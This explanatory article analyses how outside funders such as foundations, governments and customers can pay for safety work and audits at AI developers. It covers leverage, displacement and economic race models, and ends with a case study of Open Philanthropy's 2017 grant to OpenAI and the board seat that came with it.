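# Third-party funding of safety work at AI developers

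## What outside funding of safety work is, and who holds leverage

Third-party funding of safety work at AI developers means that an outside organisation pays for safety measures or audits on an AI system it does not own. The funder may be a foundation, a government or a customer. The developer is the company, laboratory or team that builds and owns the system. A safety measure is a change to the system, or to how the developer runs it, meant to reduce harm. An audit is an outside check of a system or a company that uses non-public information. Most current proposals concern frontier companies, the developers whose models are among the most capable in the world.

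In every such arrangement, one party pays, another owns the system, and someone decides what work gets done. The parties bargain mostly over who decides. In August 2026 IFP, a US think tank, proposed that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contract directly with frontier companies to support safety and security work. Its examples include subsidised computing power for alignment teams, the staff who try to make models pursue the goals their makers intend. CAISI would pay and the company would own the system, but the contract would still have to settle who chooses the experiments. If the company's own team chooses them, CAISI would be funding more of what the company already does rather than gaining a say in the research.

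### Where the boundaries lie

A developer's own safety budget falls outside the definition, because the same company pays for the work, owns it and controls it, and can change its mind without losing outside funding. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The law professor Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, according to *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

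Grants to independent researchers differ from funding for safety work at a developer. A foundation can pay a university group to study a publicly available model without the developer's permission. The developer's consent matters when the researchers need internal access, or when their results are useful only if the developer adopts them.

Developers also sometimes support outside organizations. MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, lists on its *Financial Transparency* page a March 2026 donation from OpenAI of product access worth an estimated $120,000.

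METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, is a borderline case of third-party funding. It relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its assessments count as third-party funding because donors pay for them and the company owns the model being assessed. But METR also uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. The companies it assesses provide this payment in kind and could stop it.

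### Why an outsider would pay

An unsafe AI system can hurt people who neither own nor buy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that people use to make non-consensual intimate images, where the harm to victims never appears in the company's accounts. When harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, the owner has less reason to prevent them and spends less on safety than society would want. Competition also discourages safety work, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

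AI developers may underinvest in safety even leaving aside harm to outsiders. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The seller's safety training lowers accident costs for all of those firms, but the seller recovers only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis doesn't measure the shortfall where harm to outsiders would be greatest.

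An outsider who wants a developer to do more safety work can offer to pay for it. The main alternatives are regulation and liability. Regulation requires companies to take particular measures. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish frameworks for managing risk. Liability makes a company compensate victims after harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report* finds it uncertain how well this will work for AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and several firms share responsibility.

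Arbel argues for payment partly on political grounds, because rewards can pass in the United States even though federal policy has turned against mandates. He does not treat rewards as a replacement for law. Practices that spread because someone paid for them could later become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts apply in negligence cases.

### What the money can buy

A funder can buy influence over a developer's decisions, for instance through a board seat or a right to be consulted before a release. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, obtained a board seat with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Influence can extend to decisions that nobody foresaw when the parties signed the agreement. But it is the hardest thing for a funder to specify in an agreement, because a board member can be outvoted or not told about a decision.

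A funder who pays for an audit gets something narrower, a finding about the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check of whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and of whether its systems and conduct meet the relevant standards. Both parts rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit changes the system only if the developer acts on the finding, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters its models and software. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff, can follow such changes as they happen. IFP wants CAISI to be able to place its own staff in frontier companies.

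The money can also pay for changes to the system or to how the developer runs it. The forum post *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* suggests starting with measures that cost companies very little, such as better physical security at data centres. Guards and locks are easy to describe in a contract and to inspect. Safety research is harder to buy, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable. A funder who pays for a better score may therefore get one without any safety work being done.

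Arbel takes this objection seriously but doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research, which they already have strong reasons to fund. A simpler and more likely abuse is for a company to label work it was going to do anyway as safety work and bill the funder for it.

### Terms for judging a payment

Economists and grant-makers use the term *additionality* for the safety work that happens only because of outside money. A neighbour who buys a smoke alarm for a family that was about to buy one has not made their house safer.

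*Fungibility* is a recipient's ability to move its own money elsewhere once an outsider covers a cost. A student whose grandmother pays for his textbooks can spend the book money on concert tickets. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 forum post, applies this idea to AI. It argues that companies fund safety until another dollar there brings no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. A donor who pays for commercially useful safety work therefore mostly replaces spending the company would have made, and the company can use the savings to race faster. The post concedes that the argument applies much less to work on extreme risks that has little commercial value, and that the sums freed are small because safety budgets are small.

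It also assumes that a company allocates its resources as a single, careful decision-maker would. One leader of OpenAI's safety team wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which suggests a less orderly process. If teams inside a company compete for computing power, money reserved for one team might shift some work in a way that a company-wide calculation would miss. This depends on management not taking the same amount away from that team.

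Funders try to prevent this with a *maintenance of effort* condition, which forbids the recipient from cutting its own spending when outside money arrives. ARI proposes a stricter version for AI. Companies would get a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development only if their spending exceeded the previous year's.

The choice of baseline matters. A company that spends $100 million one year, $60 million the next and $100 million in the third would pass ARI's test in the third year, although its spending has only returned to its original level. This is a mild case of a *perverse incentive*, a payment rule that rewards the recipient for creating or keeping the problem it is paid to fix.

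*Incremental cost* is how much more the safer option costs than what the owner would have done anyway. A town that wants quieter buses can pay the operator the difference in price between electric buses and the diesel ones it was about to order. Paying only the difference lets the funder do more with the same money, but someone has to establish what the owner would otherwise have done. The owner knows this best and gains by exaggerating the difference.

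A separate question is who hires the auditor. Under *auditee pays*, the organisation being inspected chooses and pays its own auditor, like a restaurant owner who hires the hygiene inspector and can find a more lenient one next year. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that such auditors will give approval without real scrutiny. They list insurers, regulator-run funds and industry-wide levies among the alternatives, but don't yet recommend any because there is so little evidence on how they perform.

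### Who holds leverage

Leverage is what one party can withhold or impose to make the other keep its side of a deal. A funder's most obvious source of leverage is money it has not yet paid. It can pay a grant in instalments, each after the developer completes a stated piece of work. Tax credits follow the same order, since the company spends first and claims the credit afterwards.

Public endorsement is another source of leverage, because a developer may want a respected foundation's or government's name beside its own. Arbel points to the Baldrige Award, a US government prize for quality in business that comes with no cash. An analysis commissioned by the government's standards institute estimated the award programme's benefits at roughly 820 times its costs, mostly from improvements that firms made while trying to win. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety on the same model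 and argues that companies cannot reliably fake prestige. His own warning about benchmarks weakens this argument, because if capability alone can raise a safety score, it can also raise a company's place on a safety leaderboard.

Contract terms are the funder's third source of leverage, and the only one that can last after the money is paid. A contract can set dates for access, require the developer to publish its findings, or require it to repay the money. ARI would require companies to publish the research for which they claim the credit and maintain a public policy on how they manage risk. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) goes further and proposes that the state take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. These terms work only if the funder can detect a breach.

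The developer has the advantage there because it controls information, access and timing. It knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up in development and how the model did on internal tests. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators often can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates case by case. Assessments rarely last more than a few weeks, and developers often limit them to days. If the developer updates the model during a test, the results can become worthless. Evaluators also have a reason to be lenient if they hope to get access to the developer's next model.

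Frontier companies often have little need for the money, either. IFP's recommended minimum for CAISI's entire budget is $84 million a year, while the largest developers take in billions. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* doubts that outsiders could pay enough for measures that are very costly to a company, especially as company valuations rise. Arbel answers with the example of the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies US tax credits for work on rare diseases. Those companies were already rich, but he credits the law with changing where they spent their next dollar. The comparison holds best for safety work that a company is already nearly willing to do, and less well for measures that would delay a product.

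A funder can lose leverage once it has paid. Suppose a foundation agrees to give a developer $6 million for safety research, and in return the developer agrees to let outside auditors examine its new model for three weeks before launch in each of the next three years. Until they sign, the foundation can withdraw without losing money or damaging its reputation. It pays the full sum on signing. The first audit goes well, but in the second year a rival announces a launch, and the developer offers the auditors only three days. The foundation can complain publicly, though this would reflect on its own judgement. It can also go to court if the contract is precise enough, or refuse further grants, though the developer may never ask for one.

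If the funder had paid $2 million after each audit, it would still hold $4 million. A developer that expected the delay to cost it $3 million in sales would then do better to let the auditors finish. If it expected to lose $30 million, it would give up the rest of the grant and launch.

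## What economic models say about subsidising safety

Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on safety next year, and a foundation gives it another $20 million restricted to safety. If the developer keeps its own safety budget unchanged, total safety spending rises to $120 million. If it cuts that budget by $10 million, the total is $110 million, and half the grant has in effect paid for something else. If it cuts the budget by $20 million, the total stays at $100 million, and the grant has bought no extra safety work. In all three cases, an accountant could truthfully confirm that the whole grant was spent on safety.

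Economists call the lost part *displacement*. A funder can reduce it by changing the rule for payment. Under a maintenance-of-effort rule, the developer gets the $20 million only if it still spends $100 million of its own. Under a matching grant, the foundation might add 20 cents to every dollar the developer spends. Total safety spending then looks like this:

| Developer's cut to its own budget | Earmarked grant | Matching grant | Maintenance-of-effort rule |
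|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| $10 million | $110 million | $108 million | $90 million |
| $20 million | $100 million | $96 million | $80 million |

Under a maintenance-of-effort rule, a developer has to give up $20 million to free up $10 million. The matching grant is less strict, because a developer content with $100 million of safety work can spend about $83 million and collect about $17 million from the foundation. But each further dollar the developer spends buys $1.20 of safety work, which gives it a reason to spend more that it wouldn't have under the plain grant.

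Neither rule catches a developer that had already planned to raise its safety budget to $120 million. It can keep its own spending at $100 million, take the grant and comply in full, because outsiders can check last year's budget but can't tell that the developer dropped a planned increase.

### Cheaper computing power in a race

The example treats the developer as if it had no rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what a subsidy does when developers are racing for a prize that only one of them can win. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, at a price *r* and divides it between performance (*Xₚ*) and safety (*Xₛ*). Two formulas turn compute into results:

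- performance: *p* = *B* · *Xₚ*^β
- safety: *s* = *A* · *Xₛ*^α / *p*^θ

*B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α set how fast results grow as it adds compute. The last parameter, θ, matters most for a funder because it sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of compute produces. θ can also be negative, in which case better performance makes safety easier.

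The quantity *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so two developers with *s* = 9 give an 81% chance of no disaster. A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses *d* if there is one. Each developer tries to maximise σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*Xₛ* + *Xₚ*), where σ is the chance of no disaster.

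Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer responds by doubling both its safety compute and its performance compute. The extra safety compute multiplies *s* by 2^α and the extra performance divides it by 2^(θβ), so safety falls whenever θβ is larger than α. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, odds of 9 to 1 in favour of avoiding disaster drop to about 6.4 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding it from 90% to 86%.

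A developer could offset this by moving a larger share of its compute into safety, but that would weaken its position in the race. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers the condition also holds in equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. Cheaper compute lowers safety if θ exceeds α/β and raises it if θ is smaller.

It is largely unknown which side of the line AI falls on. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. That is mildly encouraging about chatbots, but it is little evidence about systems able to do far more damage.

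The number of competitors may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below a critical level and raises it when the number is above. With few firms, winning is worth the danger, and extra resources can go into safety as well as speed. With many, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Dziuda concludes, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), that governments might first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

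### Which developer to pay

A funder usually picks one recipient rather than lowering the price for everyone. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a moderate discount for one of two developers often lowers overall safety, for much the same reason as a general price cut. With a larger discount, the chance of a safe outcome eventually approaches 100%, because the rival can barely compete and the favoured developer no longer has to focus on performance and can spend its discounted compute on safety.

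I would not build a funding strategy on that result. Jensen and colleagues also caution that it depends on the prize being fixed.

A developer that can charge more for a better model would keep spending on performance after its rival had dropped out. The subsidy would also have to be enormous, and whoever paid it would be choosing which developer became a monopolist.

A funder with a modest sum often has to choose between a leader and a laggard. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive at performance as the other, and let the funder halve the price of compute for either. When safety gets much harder as performance rises (a high θ), subsidising the leader does more good. A bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the leader, which can then put more into safety, whereas a subsidised laggard catches up and both developers neglect safety. At the highest values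 of θ, though, subsidising neither is safest. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, the laggard is the better recipient, because a wider gap would push it to take risks to catch up.

An experiment provides some behavioural evidence for these reactions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and players who were ahead less often. The best predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one.

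These findings from 338 participants were exploratory, made after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment also differed from the race that worries funders because a player's recklessness did not endanger the other player.

Funding whichever developer cares most about safety, regardless of who is ahead, is not always the best way to improve overall safety. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post by Jensen, works through cases where one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. In many of them, overall safety is higher if the funder subsidises the less concerned developer. That developer would cut more corners than the careful one if it fell behind. Jensen is not sure what drives the result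 but suspects it comes from the assumption that a losing developer can still cause a disaster.

The 2023 paper does find that the careful developer is the better recipient if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two developers disagree less about how hard safety is, the better recipient varies. Jensen and colleagues got all these results by solving the model at selected parameter values, so they are patterns in a simulation, not theorems.

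### Earmarks, certificates and penalties

A discount on compute leaves the developer free to spend it on speed. Jensen's summary of the 2023 work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising and that discounts for passing a safety audit would probably work much better. In a follow-up with Trager and Emery-Xu, which Jensen summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, they compare three ways of attaching conditions:

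1. The funder subsidises only the inputs to safety research.
2. An auditor checks the developer's spending plans, and the developer gets a subsidy on all its spending if the plans meet a safety threshold.
3. The auditor makes the same check, but there is no subsidy, and a developer that fails pays a penalty.

All three are better than an unrestricted compute subsidy, and the second and third can be significantly better than the first, in both cost and the safety they produce.

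Consider a hypothetical developer that would spend $100 million on safety unaided. Raising this to $140 million would reduce its profit by $15 million, after counting the commercial benefits of the extra work. An earmarked grant of $16 million would add at most $16 million of safety work, and less if the developer trimmed its own budget. A $16 million payment conditional on safety spending reaching $140 million would leave the developer $1 million better off if it accepted, so the funder would get $40 million of extra work. A credible $16 million penalty for spending less than $140 million would have the same effect, and the funder would pay only for the audit.

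The certificate also avoids having to choose a deserving recipient. A developer qualifies based on the safety it will achieve after receiving the subsidy, so a careful company that would relax once it had the money does not qualify. The US tax credit that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose is closer to the first design, since it rewards research.

Penalties are harder for a foundation to use, because it can only fine developers that have agreed to be fined. Jensen suggests that they might agree, since each may prefer a world in which everyone is careful, yet race because it expects the others to. A penalty that binds all of them removes that fear, and a developer might even want a harsher one if that is needed to restrain its rivals. Han and colleagues' *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares sanctions on unsafe developers with rewards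 for safe ones. Both can reduce risk, but sanctions can also suppress useful innovation where the danger was already low.

However, more safety work does not necessarily slow the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three companies developing AI that eventually surpasses human scientists in every field. They start with 5% of their compute in safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from an illustrative scenario. Forcing every company to raise its safety share to 25% cuts the risk to 53.6%. A common limit on the compute they put into capability research cuts it to 4.1%, mainly because development takes 69 months instead of 18, which gives safety research time to accumulate.

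Much of the gap comes from Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute. Under that assumption, five times the safety compute speeds up learning by only about 62%. Subsidies would look better if safety research responded more strongly to money.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a separate reason for caution. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Going beyond the threshold exposes both firms to disaster. In one version of the model, both firms can still end up racing even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop. A funder who speeds up safety research may therefore still need a separate agreement about the pace of development.

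### Safety along the supply chain

Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a provider and adapt it, so a funder can pay at either end of the chain. Tsoy's model, which leaves out catastrophic risks, shows how much the choice matters. An example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
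2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies bear the cost of accidents. The provider recovers only part of what its training saves them, because it has already paid for the training when bargaining starts. Suppose a piece of training would save ten agencies $1 million each and cost the provider $7 million. The industry would gain $3 million. But if the provider has equal bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it recovers only half the savings, $5 million, and does not do the training. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the remaining $2 million, but they have no way to do so when each negotiates separately. Western clothing brands faced a comparable problem with shared suppliers in Bangladesh and paid jointly for factory inspections.

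Competing agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. This gives the provider more to sell, and therefore more reason to invest, so it does not always invest too little.

In this model, displacement is one for one. Each agency has a target level of safety and tops up what the provider supplies to reach it. If the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 30, the agency adds 70. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 50, the agency adds only 50, and the total is still 100. While the agencies are still topping up, a funder can raise total safety by subsidising them, which raises their target. Subsidising the provider raises the total only once the provider covers the whole target itself.

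Subsidies raise safety and profits, at the funder's expense. Fines for accidents raise safety at no cost to the funder, but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. An audit that holds the provider to a minimum level never lowers total safety in the model, though the agencies may cut back in response, and a very strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover it.

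Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum standard can make a product less safe. They model one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts its model. In their simplest example, the two split revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 0.49 units, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety then falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

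Under a weaker rule, the same formulas give a larger drop in safety than the one from 0.5 to 0.49. At a minimum of 0.4, the developer still does better by contributing nothing, and safety falls by a fifth. Regulating both parties avoids this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Neither would keep to such a deal voluntarily, because the specialist gains by underdelivering once the developer has done its part.

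Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the simpler costs and bargaining in the earlier model. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, they set the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers can't charge them as much. Which model fits better will depend on the contract, so a funder considering certifying only the businesses that deploy AI would benefit from reading it.

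### What an auditor would have to know

All these models treat safety as a number, and the proposals that perform best depend on someone measuring it. Jensen's certificate relies on an auditor who can work out from a spending plan how safe the resulting system will be. To do that, the auditor must know *A*, the productivity of safety research, which the developers disagree about in the 2023 model. Suppose the certificate requires odds of 99 to 1 against disaster, and the auditor believes safety research is twice as productive as it really is. The developer passes with true odds of about 50 to 1, so the risk of disaster is about 2% instead of 1%, and no one is likely to notice the error before a disaster happens.

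Measuring results instead of plans would help where failures are common. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) propose that the EU pay a set reward to the first developer whose model reaches a given safety milestone, such as a level of factual accuracy. They recognise that developers will optimise for the measure. If the test counts forbidden keywords, a developer can remove the words and leave the harmful content. A model that refuses to answer anything would also score perfectly on many safety tests. They would therefore have outsiders try to make the model misbehave, and would also test its general usefulness.

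Rehse and colleagues argue that imperfect measures of safety are good enough, since investors have committed billions to AI based on imperfect measures of capability. But investors soon find out whether customers will pay for a product, whereas a funder who buys protection against a rare catastrophe may never learn whether the protection was effective.

Developers tend to already have reason to fix the failures that are easiest to measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and expects fierce competition to make developers invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. A chatbot that invents fewer facts, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. The same paper argues that frontier companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, where an outsider's money is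 less likely to replace their own. A funder of that research may have to pay for inputs, with a maintenance-of-effort rule, because there is no result an auditor could reliably certify.

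## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

A funder that can't specify the safety work it wants can pay for a say in the developer's decisions instead. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried this in March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, and he and one other board member would oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. The money was general support, which a recipient can spend as it likes, and the foundation received no shares.

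OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this proposal. A research grant would have been easier to track, but OpenAI could have reacted by cutting its own safety budget. With general support, the foundation gave up any say in how OpenAI spent the money and relied on Karnofsky's presence.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the funding. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that did leading research and were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation distrusted plans that reached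 more than ten years ahead, and thought a working relationship would be easier to adapt than a bet on one line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

The foundation disclosed that it already had close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had ranked OpenAI and DeepMind highly "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors".

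The published terms did not require OpenAI to hire safety researchers, reserve computing power for them, delay a release or remain a non-profit. They also did not specify who would succeed Karnofsky on the board. The foundation planned informal annual reviews and a deeper one before any renewal, when it would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. It did not publicly make the second or third instalment depend on the answer.

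### What the foundation could withhold

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was about a fifth of what OpenAI actually received from donors, though only 3% of the $1 billion pledged at its launch. The $1 billion figure was meant partly to impress. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for a number well above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. Musk eventually gave less than $45 million, and the other donors together gave more than $90 million.

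The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* allow a comparison with each year's budget:

| Year | Donations received | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million | 89% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million | 19% |

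These totals don't show when each instalment arrived. But OpenAI's net assets at the end of 2017 were smaller than a single instalment, so a threat to withhold the next one would have been serious.

In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over whether to turn OpenAI into a company, Elon Musk threatened to stop funding it until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Within two days, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and the other founders said they were willing to keep the non-profit. Altman later testified that the loss of Musk's quarterly donations left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports.

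In the same week Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and had possibly offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky had not made a firm offer. If it is accurate, the foundation was bargaining with money it had not yet promised, and its existing grant gave it little leverage.

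Donors soon lost this leverage. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. It hoped to raise $100 million in donations in 2018 and got half of that. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. One of them, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That was more than the foundation had promised over three years. In 2021 the non-profit received $3,066 in donations.

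The foundation had little leverage over OpenAI, partly by choice. It generally avoids supplying a large share of an organisation's income, because the recipient may become dependent on it and the public may hold it responsible for what the recipient does. It was comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had other donors, but those donors also made it easier for OpenAI to do without the foundation.

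### Whether OpenAI was buying an endorsement

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy gave more than money for its seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was 3% of OpenAI's pledged funding, which some observers considered a bargain for a seat. Hoffman reasoned that OpenAI hardly needed the money, so it must have been getting something else, most obviously the foundation's public support. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman worried that people deciding where to give money or effort would take it as approval, and that other AI safety groups' silence about OpenAI's faults would then look like a consensus, because the foundation funded them too.

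Readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that a billion dollars in pledges did not mean it had that much money. The filings support the second objection, since $10 million was nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. Hoffman replied that if the money was significant, the foundation was helping to expand an organisation that was making AI more dangerous.

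The price was therefore not low enough to prove that OpenAI wanted an endorsement, though it may have wanted one anyway. Its leaders did consider the value of public associations. In 2016 Microsoft offered them $60 million of computing power for $10 million, on terms that included OpenAI promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the promotion clause made him "nauseous", and that not looking like Microsoft's marketing arm was worth far more than $50 million. Microsoft dropped the clause.

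An insider on the funder's side, who later reread messages from the time and spoke to Karnofsky, says that OpenAI did not sell the board seat. According to the insider, Altman invited the foundation to take part and would not have minded a refusal, and young companies routinely offer board seats to their larger backers. The grant page differs slightly, describing the partnership as part of the foundation's response to a request for research money. The insider's account is also compatible with much of Hoffman's argument. If Altman did not mind whether the foundation gave money, he presumably valued Karnofsky's advice or the foundation's name, but it is unclear from the account which.

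An endorsement could also have helped OpenAI recruit. Critics of the grant believe it encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs there. One defender guesses that such people's work at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and considers the effect of the $30 million tiny by comparison. But this defender thinks most of them would have worked there without the grant, so little of the blame belongs to it even if the guess is right.

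### Whether the money sped up AI

The insider gives almost no weight to the idea that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the foundation, which is plainly right, since OpenAI had already been running for over a year. The insider thinks that with $30 million less, it would have run short of cash sooner and turned to investors before 2019. The emails support this. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, reported that the people he was talking to had some appetite for donations and "very large appetite for investments". If the insider is right, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down by postponing its move to a for-profit company.

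A sceptic compares frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that would attract big investors. With these made-up figures, the $30 million grant would fund thirty extra draws and give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, but only if OpenAI could not have found the money elsewhere. The insider, who sat on the board of another AI laboratory, adds that investors there did not wait for a breakthrough and invested on the basis of a good story and modest milestones.

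Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview, though he agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare. He thought it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been bad for the world, and said the grant was a separate matter because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. This defence depends on what he achieved on OpenAI's board.

### What happened to the seat

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* counts six directors at the end of 2017, including Karnofsky. By March 2019 he was one of eight, three of whom were OpenAI employees. His seat had become more important because the non-profit's board now controlled a company with investors. Karnofsky gained a vote over that company without a renegotiation of the grant.

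The payments were due to end in 2020. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until the autumn of 2021, when he resigned over a conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother Dario start Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI. The foundation lost its place on the board because of the same friendships that had helped bring the two organisations together.

OpenAI (2021) announced in September that Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was joining its board. She had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes her as his successor. Loeber assumed that Open Philanthropy's seat was permanent and that Karnofsky had picked her to fill it. A reader replied that the agreement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended her but not appointed her.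 Either way, she did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board.

Three other directors left in 2023 and the board did not replace them. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a press report that the members had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should fill the vacancies. On 17 November 2023 four of the remaining six, including Toner, dismissed Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, left the board.

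Toner's vote was less decisive than it looks. With her seat empty and the other votes unchanged, the board would still have dismissed Altman by three votes to two. An ally of Altman in that seat would have produced a tie. Defenders of the grant point out that for a few days it seemed quite possible that Altman would not return. But the board could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company, and by 2023 OpenAI depended on both.

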